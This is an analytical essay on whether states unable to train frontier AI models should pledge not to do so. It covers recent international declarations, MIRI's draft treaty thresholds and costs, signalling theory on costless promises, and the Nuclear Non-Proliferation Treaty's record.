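# Restraint pledges from states that could not train frontier AI models

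## Restraint pledges, frontier training and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A restraint pledge is a state's promise about its own conduct. In AI governance, the state promises not to carry out frontier training or permit it on its territory. Frontier training means training an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would have every state make this promise, just as nearly every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

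Most states could not break a pledge to refrain from training frontier AI models, even if they wanted to. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a lot of money, and staff with expertise that few countries have. An incapable state, as the term is used here, is one that lacks these things and will continue to lack them for the next few years. If Moldova, for example, promised not to train a frontier model, it would be giving up something it cannot do, and it is fair to ask what anyone would gain.

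A pledge by Moldova not to train frontier AI models might achieve nothing. But other governments might learn something from it about Moldova's intentions, and it might bind a Moldovan government twenty years from now, when the country could train such models. It might also add to the pressure on the states that can already train them. The pledge might matter less for what Moldovan engineers do than for what Moldova refuses to host, sell or let across its border. Much of the evidence on these questions comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because most of the states that joined it had neither a bomb nor any prospect of one.

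### A pledge and a call on others

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a joint statement by national leaders that calls on others to act, though it is easy to mistake for a restraint pledge. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. The leaders ask companies to write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states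 when models cross capability thresholds.

Nearly all the signatories represent UN member states, so two of the three requests are partly addressed to themselves. But they have made no commitment that would stop a training run, and none of them renounces frontier training in the text, either for the state itself or for companies in its territory. If Kenya had the money for a national frontier laboratory, its president could open one without breaching the declaration. The Straits Times observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that the declaration does not outright suggest a slowdown. It is also non-binding, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and it sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency or compulsory testing regime.

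The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gave the official count of signatories at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of the leaders were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, gave the number of countries as 21 and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent.

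The list is still open to other leaders. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to the Romanian news report *Dan Neculăescu* (Calea Europeană, 2026), though attending does not mean they signed anything.

*Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, reporter.gr's Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the governments that press hardest for global controls as mainly consumers of AI, without the leading companies on their territory. That description fits the list as a whole but not some of the countries on it, since Germany, Canada and the Emirates all have money, chips and people who train large models. The Call is therefore not a reliable sample of what states that cannot train frontier models think, still less a set of promises from them.

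Six governments went somewhat further in Paris on 9 November 2026. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), together with ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. The governments promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format. According to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, they also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and mean to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

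Unlike most of the September requests, these are promises about the signatories' own conduct. But they concern testing, disclosure and liability, so a government can keep all of them while a company within its borders trains the largest model in the world. In a restraint pledge, a state must make a promise about its own conduct, and that promise must be to give up frontier training.

### What frontier training takes, and who has it

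The specialised chips used to train frontier AI models are scarce. Developers connect thousands of them in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, contained 200,000 AI chips, had cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. Developers also need engineers who can keep such a machine working on one job for months, and only a few companies employ many of them.

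In the same dataset of some 500 systems, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are from early 2025, and the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so they show only the rough distribution. They also count machines by location, whether or not the host country's government could use them.

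For the purposes of a pledge, the states outside the two leaders fall into three groups.

The largest group consists of states with no big computing cluster. Moldova and Sierra Leone are clear cases. Nobody could train a frontier model on their territory today, so such a state could come close to training one only by paying for chips in another country.

Other states host large clusters that foreign companies own. In Malaysia, for example, American and Chinese firms have put data centres in Johor. The Malaysian government has no frontier programme and could hardly start one with those firms' chips unless it seized them. But a foreign company might do frontier training in Johor, so a Malaysian promise not to permit it would rule out a real possibility from the first day.

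Other states have a national programme, public or private, that is below the frontier. Several companies that signed the Paris declaration come out of such programmes: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany) and Sakana AI (Japan). These states have trained staff and some chips of their own, and their main limitation is scale. They are the most likely later entrants, meaning states that are incapable when they make the pledge and gain the means afterwards. Some of them might already dispute being called incapable.

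The groups overlap. The United Arab Emirates fits two of them, because a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi trains its own Falcon models and the Emirati firm G42 is building a data-centre campus for American companies. The grouping is still useful because the same treaty clause would require quite different things of Moldova, Malaysia and Canada.

### The threshold decides who is incapable

The discussion so far has used the term "frontier training" without defining its boundary. A treaty has to set one, and its choice affects which states are promising to forgo something they could not do anyway.

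The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would eventually cover as many countries as possible. They argue for broad coverage because any country left out could catch up with those that stopped. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. They expect that most states would follow the two leaders, encouraged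 by access to AI infrastructure and other benefits, with sanctions held in reserve.

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a similar treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article IV is a full restraint pledge, in which each party agrees not to conduct training runs above a set size or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. Under Article I, each party also agrees to assist, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures by other parties against development in states that stay outside the treaty.

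Both texts measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which specialists count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden. Between 10^22 and 10^24 a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring, and below 10^22 it may do as it likes. The version on the book's website adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 for post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists. To make cheating hard, both versions also forbid concentrations of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia processor that became a standard unit for counting AI hardware.)

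A number like 10^24 sounds enormous, so it is worth turning into money. The treaty draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 x 10^14. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that each does 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rating. Then

10^24 ÷ (4 x 10^14) = 2.5 x 10^9 chip-seconds,

and dividing by 3,600 gives about 694,000 chip-hours. At a rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the smallest forbidden run costs between $1.4 million and $2.1 million. The same arithmetic gives the other sizes.

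| Operations in the run | Place in the MIRI scheme | H100-hours | Rent at $2–3 an hour | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | monitoring begins | 6,900 | $14,000–21,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | ban begins | 694,000 | $1.4–2.1 million | 29 days |
| 5 x 10^24 | forbidden | 3.5 million | $7–10 million | 5 months |
| 5 x 10^26 | forbidden | 347 million | $0.7–1.0 billion | 40 years |

The rent of $2 to $3 an hour is an assumption, and rents change, but the purchase price in the treaty draft gives a rough check. The draft puts sixteen H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so rental income would cover a chip's price after 14 to 21 months of continuous hire. That seems plausible for an owner who also has to pay for the building and electricity. The calculation is different for newer chips, and Scher and colleagues base their own cost estimates on October 2025 rents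 for the B200, a later Nvidia model.

None of this changes the conclusion much. If the hourly rent were $6, the run at the threshold would cost $4.2 million. Salaries, data and failed trial runs would raise the total, perhaps several times over, but a ministry of education spends sums of that size without a debate in parliament.

States that cannot train a frontier model could often still carry out a training run that breaks Article IV. Moldova, for example, cannot train a frontier model, but it could very probably raise the money for such a run. It would also need a cloud company willing to rent it the chips and a few engineers who knew how to use them.

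The United Arab Emirates has already passed the threshold. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion adjustable parameters, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using machines rented from Amazon. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives an estimate of 3.8 x 10^24 operations for the training.

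Germany's publicly funded JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If the whole machine worked on a single run at the rate assumed above, it would cross the line of 10^24 operations in about 29 hours.

If the threshold were raised to 5 x 10^26 FLOP, most states would be far from able to reach it, as is usually assumed, and the exceptions would be few enough to name. A training run of that size costs 500 times as much as one at the MIRI threshold, up to a billion dollars for the chip time alone. It would take 1,000 chips four decades to finish, and JUPITER about 20 months with no other users.

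MIRI's researchers deliberately set a low threshold. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They add that some models close to the 2025 frontier were only a little above it, such as DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 x 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 x 10^24. Developers also keep learning to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a training run at the threshold produces a better model each year. These are reasonable arguments for a low threshold, but it means the pledge would take away weaker states' ability to build a decent model of their own for a few million dollars.

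The treaty would also create work for states that could not train frontier models. The largest cluster that may stay unmonitored is two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. Running day and night, they would take about five years to reach the banned amount of training compute, which is presumably why the drafters can tolerate them. They would reach the 10^22 reporting threshold in 18 days. A training run at a university department in a country with no AI industry could therefore oblige the government to file a report, including the training code, with the new international agency. The government would first need a law that lets it find out about the run. It would also have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find any larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, and it would pay a share of the agency's budget on a scale derived from the UN's. These compliance burdens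 would fall on a state even if it never wanted to do what the treaty forbids.

Under the treaty draft, the agency's technical staff can propose new thresholds, and its director-general can impose an urgent change for thirty days before the executive council has to approve it. A state that signs is therefore agreeing to a limit that others may later change, and if they lowered it, the state would have given up more than it expected. A pledge that named only "frontier" models, with no numerical threshold, would become less restrictive as the frontier advanced, leaving a state free to train next decade what only the leading companies can train now.

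### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the notes to If Anyone Builds It. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

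The treaty does not classify states by their capability to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan, whose industries could have produced one, joined in the same class as Lesotho and made an identically worded promise. That class therefore includes both states that gave up an option and states that had none, and anyone who wants to know what the treaty did for the second group has to separate them case by case.

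Under Article I of the treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II contains the restraint pledge, in which each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

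Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. Each state sets out the practical details in a separate agreement with the IAEA, which already existed when diplomats negotiated the treaty. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the routine procedures for as long as they stay that way. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. A country with no reactor and no physicists can still breach this rule if a trading company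 ships such goods from its port.

Article IV compensates the non-nuclear members by affirming the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for those purposes. In Article VI, every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The non-nuclear members have complained about the results ever since.

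MIRI's drafts borrow a good deal from this design, including an inspectorate and a promise of access to the benefits of the technology. The main difference is that no class of member may continue training above the threshold. The United States and China would accept the same limit as Moldova, though at present it would constrain them more. Some states have privileges only in the governing bodies. Scher and colleagues start with an executive council of the United States and China alone, while the text on the book's website reserves seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT.

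The NPT's members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Under Article X, a party may still withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever having joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

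## What a costless promise tells other states

The usual objection to a restraint pledge from an incapable state is that the state gives up nothing it could do, and that a state that will one day break the pledge would sign as readily as one that will keep it. If so, Moldova's signature gives other governments no reason to change their minds about Moldova. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, meaning that honest and dishonest speakers alike can make or break it without penalty.

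A pledge can tell other states something about the signer even if the signer gives up nothing. A signature is evidence about a state only if future violators sign at a different rate from everyone else, and this is true whether or not signing requires a sacrifice. The objection that a pledge without sacrifice is uninformative therefore depends on the claim that future violators would sign as readily as anyone else. It is also only partly true that the signer gives up nothing under a low threshold like MIRI's, where a forbidden run might cost a couple of million dollars.

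A future violator may have no plan to break its pledge when it signs. Most of the governments that might break a pledge in 2045 do not exist yet. Moldova's present ministers may be entirely sincere, but they may have no idea what their successors will want, so they cannot reveal it by signing.

### When free words inform

Costless statements often carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that can hire an applicant, Sally, for a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she is not. She then tells the truth, and the firm believes her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. Now suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor her work. Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she claims high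 ability either way and the firm learns nothing. Her claim is costless in both cases, but it is informative only in the first, where she wants the firm to know her true ability.

Most governments considering a restraint pledge would benefit from making it whether or not they meant it. A government that secretly hopes to train a frontier model wants others to think it harmless, since it could lose access to chips if they became suspicious. But some governments are open about their ambitions. A government trying to attract investors and engineers to a national AI programme has a reason to refuse even a costless pledge, because renouncing frontier training would put them off. Other states can therefore use a costless pledge to identify openly ambitious governments, but not secretly ambitious ones.

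Speakers often want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker reveals only which of several broad bands the truth lies in. In an invented example, each government's commitment to restraint has a score from 0 to 1, the scores are spread evenly, and each government knows only its own. Each wants others to overestimate its score by 0.1 but no more, because a reputation for total renunciation would scare off investors. If governments announced exact scores, each would add 0.1, listeners would subtract it, and the governments would add more.

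Suppose instead that a government can only sign or decline, and that those above 0.3 sign. Other states then estimate a signatory at 0.65, the average of 0.3 and 1, and a refuser at 0.15, the average of 0 and 0.3. A government at 0.2 would like others to estimate it at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it declines. A government at exactly 0.3 would like others to estimate it at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent. No government has an incentive to switch, so others can learn from a free signature that the signatory is probably not below 0.3.

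The cut-off in this example is 0.5 minus twice the desired exaggeration. If governments want to look 0.25 better than they are, the cut-off falls to zero, so every state signs and the others learn nothing from its signature. This is awkward for a treaty that rewards members with chips or access to AI infrastructure, as MIRI's researchers propose. The rewards bring in more states, but they also give every state a stronger reason to exaggerate its commitment.

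A pledge is also a promise about conduct, and Farrell and Rabin add a further test for promises, which is whether the speaker has a reason to keep the promise if listeners believe it. In their example, two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8 from the rabbits. A hunter who expects her partner to go after the stag will do the same. Two rival states are in this position if each would stay out of frontier training as long as the other did, and exchanging costless pledges might help them.

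The economist Robert Aumann objected that even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits wants her partner to chase the stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. Her promise to hunt the stag is therefore no evidence that she will. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this objection but suspected that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. That could matter to two countries with national programmes a few years behind the frontier. It matters much less to Moldova and Sierra Leone, which have no decision to coordinate yet.

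### Paying now or paying later

A state can also make its promise costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do so. Leaders can sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover, for instance on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to face a penalty if they don't follow through, such as punishment by voters. A state that pledged restraint would sink costs by paying for an inspectorate, and tie its hands by accepting sanctions for any breach.

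In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by spending money up front or by making it less attractive to back down later. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev found that bluffing becomes possible when a single act does both. Mobilisation is one such act, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. Inspection rights would be another, because they cost something to set up and make a later breach harder to hide. A state that accepts them might therefore still be bluffing.

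Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied these ideas to joining treaties. Punishment under a treaty is seldom harsh enough to stop every member from breaking its word. She cites a finding that allies fail to honour their commitments in about 25 per cent of wars. A cost of entry can help keep unreliable states out. Suppose that a reliable state gains 10 from membership, and that an unreliable one gains 6 by joining, cheating and taking its punishment. If the members set the cost of entry between 6 and 10, only the reliable state joins. Below 6 both join, and above 10 neither does.

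Martin's main example is world trade. Former colonies could join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) with essentially no bargaining. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), has put applicants through long and contentious negotiations since 1995. Demands had begun to rise before then. Mexico agreed entry terms in 1979 but did not take them up, and in 1985 it had to accept much longer and more precise commitments. Martin regards this as preliminary support for the idea that members screen applicants. The rising demands could also reflect ordinary bargaining, since one analyst she quotes observed that negotiators feel secure in demanding a lot when an applicant is desperate to join.

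An entry fee would work badly as a test of sincerity for states that cannot train frontier models. In Martin's model, an unreliable state can cheat as soon as others cooperate with it. Sierra Leone would be unable to cheat for years, and until then it would get the same benefits from membership whatever its government intended. A government that planned a breach in 2045 would therefore value membership about as much as one that did not, and a fee that deterred one would probably deter the other. Terms that tie a government's hands are more promising because they penalize it only if it breaks the pledge.

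### Signatories and refusers

Suppose that 20 of 200 states, or 10 per cent, will break a restraint pledge if they get the chance. If signing is free and all 200 sign, the share of future violators among the signatories is still 10 per cent, so other states cannot use a signature to judge which states will keep the pledge.

If signing brings inspections, and 40 per cent of future violators and 95 per cent of the others still sign, then 8 of the 179 signatories (about 4.5 per cent) and 12 of the 21 refusers (about 57 per cent) are future violators. Refusing is much stronger evidence about a state's future conduct than signing, because future violators are 12 times as likely as other states to refuse and about 0.4 times as likely to sign.

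Whether a fall from 10 to 4.5 per cent matters depends on how much other states could lose or gain by cooperating. In Martin's model, a state cooperates with a member if the odds that the member is reliable exceed the harm from being cheated divided by the benefit of cooperating with an honest one. The odds that a signatory is reliable are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1, without inspections and 171 to 8, or about 21 to 1, with them. If a government were deciding whether to let its companies sell chips to signatories, inspections would change its decision only if a sale to a violator did between 9 and 21 times as much harm as a sale to an honest state did good.

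All of this depends on the invented signing rates, and other rates are just as plausible:

| Terms of the pledge | Future violators who sign | Other states that sign | Violators among signatories | Violators among refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 10% | nobody refuses |
| Inspections | 8 of 20 | 171 of 180 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Inspections that violators hardly fear | 18 of 20 | 171 of 180 | 9.5% | 18% |
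| Inspections that honest states find expensive | 8 of 20 | 135 of 180 | 5.6% | 21% |

The row in which violators hardly fear inspections is probably the closest to the truth for states that can't train frontier models. A government that hopes to train one in twenty years can safely admit inspectors today, because there is nothing to find. In the last row, honest states stay out because they can't manage the paperwork, so other states can infer much less about a state's intentions from its refusal. That is one argument for paying poor states' compliance costs.

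### What a good compliance record shows

Even if nearly every member kept the pledge for ten years, that might not answer the cheap-talk objection. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little.

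Downs and colleagues compare this to a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. The players make equally few mistakes in both, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

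The school-board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose depth, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate how depth affects enforcement with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

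A ban on frontier training would barely change what an incapable state does, at least if the threshold is high. Suppose that 160 of 190 parties are incapable. The treaty would have a compliance rate of at least 84 per cent on its first day, even if no state had changed its behaviour. If half of the 30 capable parties then broke it, the rate would still be 92 per cent. Anyone who credited the treaty with the restraint of the 160 would be mistaking a selection effect for an effect of the treaty. Selection effects are also the main difficulty in statistical tests of the NPT.

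A treaty can also sort states without restraining them. Martin describes Jana von Stein's study of an International Monetary Fund rule, Article VIII, under which governments promise not to restrict certain currency payments. Von Stein found that the rule screened out states that would have had trouble complying and did not further constrain those that signed. Other states can learn from such a signature that a government is likely to comply, but the rule does not cause the compliance.

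### Whether shallow treaties deepen

Defenders of shallow treaties reply that members can deepen them later, because membership gives states officials who know the subject and regular meetings at which to agree stricter rules. The ozone treaties are the most encouraging case. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding limits on ozone-depleting emissions, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later, and its parties then tightened them from halving the main chemicals to phasing them out completely. But Downs and colleagues cite research which found that the protocol largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

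They found the cases of trade and oil tankers more impressive. When GATT members agreed to lower many more trade barriers and create the WTO, they also made penalties much easier to impose. A government could veto a ruling against itself under GATT, but only a unanimous vote can stop one under the WTO. For tankers, the rules from 1954 to 1978 limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the owner of about $20,000 a day.

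Agreements without penalties had worse results. The Mediterranean countries agreed on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and Downs and colleagues report that pollution kept increasing. The main exceptions are the arms-control treaties at the end of the Cold War, which cut weapons deeply despite having no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these because the Soviet political system was disappearing.

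The history only partly supports the reply. Shallow treaties do sometimes deepen, but in the trade and tanker cases the members also found a way to penalize cheating. Downs and colleagues chose their examples to rebut scholars who dismissed enforcement, so the examples cannot show how often deepening succeeds. The examples also stop in 1996. The tanker rules took 24 years to become effective, and Finke argues that AI develops too fast for a treaty to begin as the Vienna Convention did. He wants limits in force from the start.

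Downs and colleagues also ask whether governments must choose between a strict treaty with few members and a lax one with many, and say they do not know. A ban on frontier training might avoid that choice, because the same clause would require a great deal of the United States and almost nothing of Moldova. But 190 governments might still negotiate inspections only as strict as the least willing of them would accept.

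### Terms that would make the pledge informative

To make the signature of a state that can't train frontier models more credible, the treaty needs terms that burden a future violator more than an honest state. Four such terms are worth considering, and the burdens given for them are rough judgements.

Under a reporting requirement, each state would declare its large computing clusters, its imports of AI chips and any training run above the reporting threshold. A state with no clusters could probably do this with one or two part-time officials and some customs data. Reporting would cost more under a threshold as low as MIRI's, which would cover university training runs. A violator would have to lie in writing, and other states could compare its report with the sellers' records. A missing report is much weaker evidence of a violation than a false one. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties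 to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, though the plans were due that February, and it is unlikely that all of the other 137 were hiding something.

**Inspection rights.** A state with nothing to inspect would have to do little more than pass a law admitting inspectors and host an occasional visit, and the NPT already has lighter rules for small nuclear programmes. The burden would be greater for Malaysia, because the foreign owners of its data centres would want their trade secrets protected. A state should grant inspection rights before it has anything to inspect, so that they are already in force if a later government wants secrecy. Of the four terms, this one best separates violators from honest states, though if a state can't yet train frontier models, inspections wouldn't burden a violator there for years.

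A domestic criminal law would make it an offence for anyone in the country to carry out frontier training. The state would have to draft the law, then authorise and train an official to investigate, which is a real burden for a small justice ministry. The law would restrain companies more than the government, which could repeal it or decline to prosecute. But repeal is usually public, so it would warn other states and give opponents at home a chance to object.

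The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70 per cent of 86 agreements that other researchers compared. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be able to leave in time if a state outside the agreement starts to catch up.

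If a state cannot yet train frontier models, its neighbours would want to know that it was leaving the treaty before it could build or rent what it needed to train them. This is a reason to require at least a year's notice of withdrawal. Such a clause does not constrain the state while it has no programme, but it would somewhat limit a later government that wanted one. It would deter a government that expected to leave openly, but not one that meant to stay in the treaty and cheat.

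## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members or only sorted them

North Korea is the only member to have left the NPT and built nuclear weapons. The more members wanted a bomb, the more impressive that record is for a restraint pledge.

### How many members ever considered a bomb

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched a programme, and ten acquired deliverable weapons.

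These totals cover all states. Counting only the NPT's non-nuclear members excludes nine of the 31: the five nuclear-weapon states, the three that built weapons without joining (India, Israel and Pakistan), and North Korea. That leaves 22 countries that explored a programme and eight that launched one. The eight include South Africa, which dismantled its weapons before it joined in 1991. The treaty has roughly 185 non-nuclear members, so about 12 per cent of them have ever explored a weapon and about 4 per cent have launched a programme.

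Researchers disagree about these numbers because governments hide their programmes and because what counts as one isn't obvious. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way 2004) distinguishes three stages: exploring weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) counts a programme from when a country's top decision maker authorised it, so years of tentative research might count in one dataset but not the other. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found 36 states with nuclear weapons activities of some kind, a figure cited in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010). Even the summaries of Bleek's paper by its two publishers differ, with one giving seventeen programmes and the other sixteen.

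These differences do not change the overall picture. Müller and Schmidt count about 27 non-nuclear members, or 15 per cent, that had any weapons activities. As far as anyone knows, around 160 states never came near a programme. PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a model to predict proliferation, but so few states were at any stage of proliferation in the current year that its researchers also had to test the model on past years.

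Those 160 or so states are the closest match in the nuclear record to states that cannot train frontier models. The match is not exact, because some of them, such as Finland and Belgium, ran nuclear power stations and could probably have built a bomb. That puts them nearer to Canada's position in AI than to Moldova's.

Several of the other 22 looked into a bomb and dropped the idea before the NPT existed, so not all of them broke a promise. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives five examples of members that secretly pursued weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

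### Why so many joined

Most members gave up little by joining the treaty. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined between 1968 and 2000, and estimated how a country's circumstances affected its chance of joining in any given year. Potter reports their finding that countries joined relatively quickly if they faced few threats or would have found a bomb technically or economically difficult to build. Countries that gave up more by renouncing the bomb tended to join late.

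Several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out of the treaty in its early years. An essay republished by Bunk, an American history website, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Argentina called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

A state that gave up little by joining had no reason to refuse, but it still needed a reason to take the trouble. *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig 2019) groups the possible incentives under security, norms, economics and status. The main economic incentive was access to civil nuclear technology. This seems to have mattered to at least some later members, because their representatives told Potter privately that their governments would have hesitated to join if they had foreseen that India would get nuclear trade while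 staying outside the treaty.

Larger powers also applied pressure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded during the Cold War to keep their own allies from building weapons. CSIS finds this convincing for that period but notes that Argentina, Brazil, China and France all joined the treaty after the Cold War. *A subtle call to greatness* offers the explanation that a state that did not want to join had opportunities to evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and lost them when only the United States was left.

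When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, the US State Department bought air tickets and hotel rooms for delegates from Pacific island states so that they could vote. Those governments had no objection to the treaty, but they might not have paid to attend themselves.

A state may also join because its rivals have made the same promise or might make it. More than a hundred governments made statements at the 1995 conference. Potter, who advised Kyrgyzstan's delegation there, was struck by how consistently they described the treaty as good for their own countries. Some said it had reduced arms racing in their region or made them more confident of an adversary's peaceful intentions.

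Exchanging promises makes most sense for two states that could each build a nuclear bomb. Lesotho was presumably safer once South Africa, which surrounds it, joined the treaty. But Lesotho had already been a member for about twenty years, and its promise had evidently not stopped South Africa from building nuclear weapons during that time.

### The case that the treaty only sorts

The political scientist Richard Betts argued that the NPT is an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it. On this view, the members' good record is a selection effect. CSIS reports a related argument that the NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own and could hardly hold back a state that believed its security was at stake.

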